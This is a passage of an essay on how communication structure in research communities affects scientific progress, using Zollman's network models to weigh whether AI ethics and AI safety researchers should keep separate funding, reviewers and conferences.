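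Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, used computer models to study how communication affects this choice. In "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" (2007), simulated scientists try whichever of two methods they think is better and share their results with their neighbours in a network. When everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early ones can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Less connected communities were slower to agree but more often agreed on the better method.

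The groups still need contact later, as an example with invented numbers shows. If two groups each independently have a 30% chance of wrongly giving up on the better method, the chance that both do so is 9%. A single community with pooled data might have a 20% chance of the same mistake, so separation makes it less likely that everyone abandons the better method. But there is also a 42% chance that exactly one of the two groups gives up (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). That group can correct its mistake if the two eventually compare results. Otherwise, it will go on using the worse method.

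The benefit of separation also depends on the problem. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's model in "In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?" (2017) and found that sparse communication helped only when learning was difficult, for example because the two methods were almost equally good or the experiments were small. Detecting deception in AI models may be such a problem, since researchers disagree about methods and have few confirmed cases. Separation makes less sense when one method is clearly better, or when a delay in reaching agreement would harm people.

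These arguments support separation between groups that use different methods. If American and Chinese laboratories stopped talking but kept working on the same few methods, they would gain little variety. An analyst who finds two communities separating should therefore check whether their methods differ more than before.

Ethics researchers have another reason to keep their own agenda. Silva points out that most research documenting how AI harms Black communities relies on evidence from people, deployed systems and audits, which safety papers rarely use. If ethics researchers joined a larger safety community whose reviewers expected benchmark results, some of that work might never be published. A merger could also worsen the competition for money and attention that critics of AI safety already complain about.

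Safety researchers have reason to value outside critics too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnographic study that found close-knit networks and shared jargon in the AI safety community, and a risk that its members would come to think alike. People who don't depend on that community for jobs or invitations are better placed to question its assumptions.

The case for keeping ethics and safety research separate is strongest for funding, reviewers and conferences. It is weaker as a reason to ignore each other's results on problems both communities study, such as why a model gave a particular answer. Ethics researchers could keep their independence and still test their methods on the same models as safety researchers. In publication data, this would appear as few joint papers but steady citations of each other's recent work on the shared problems.
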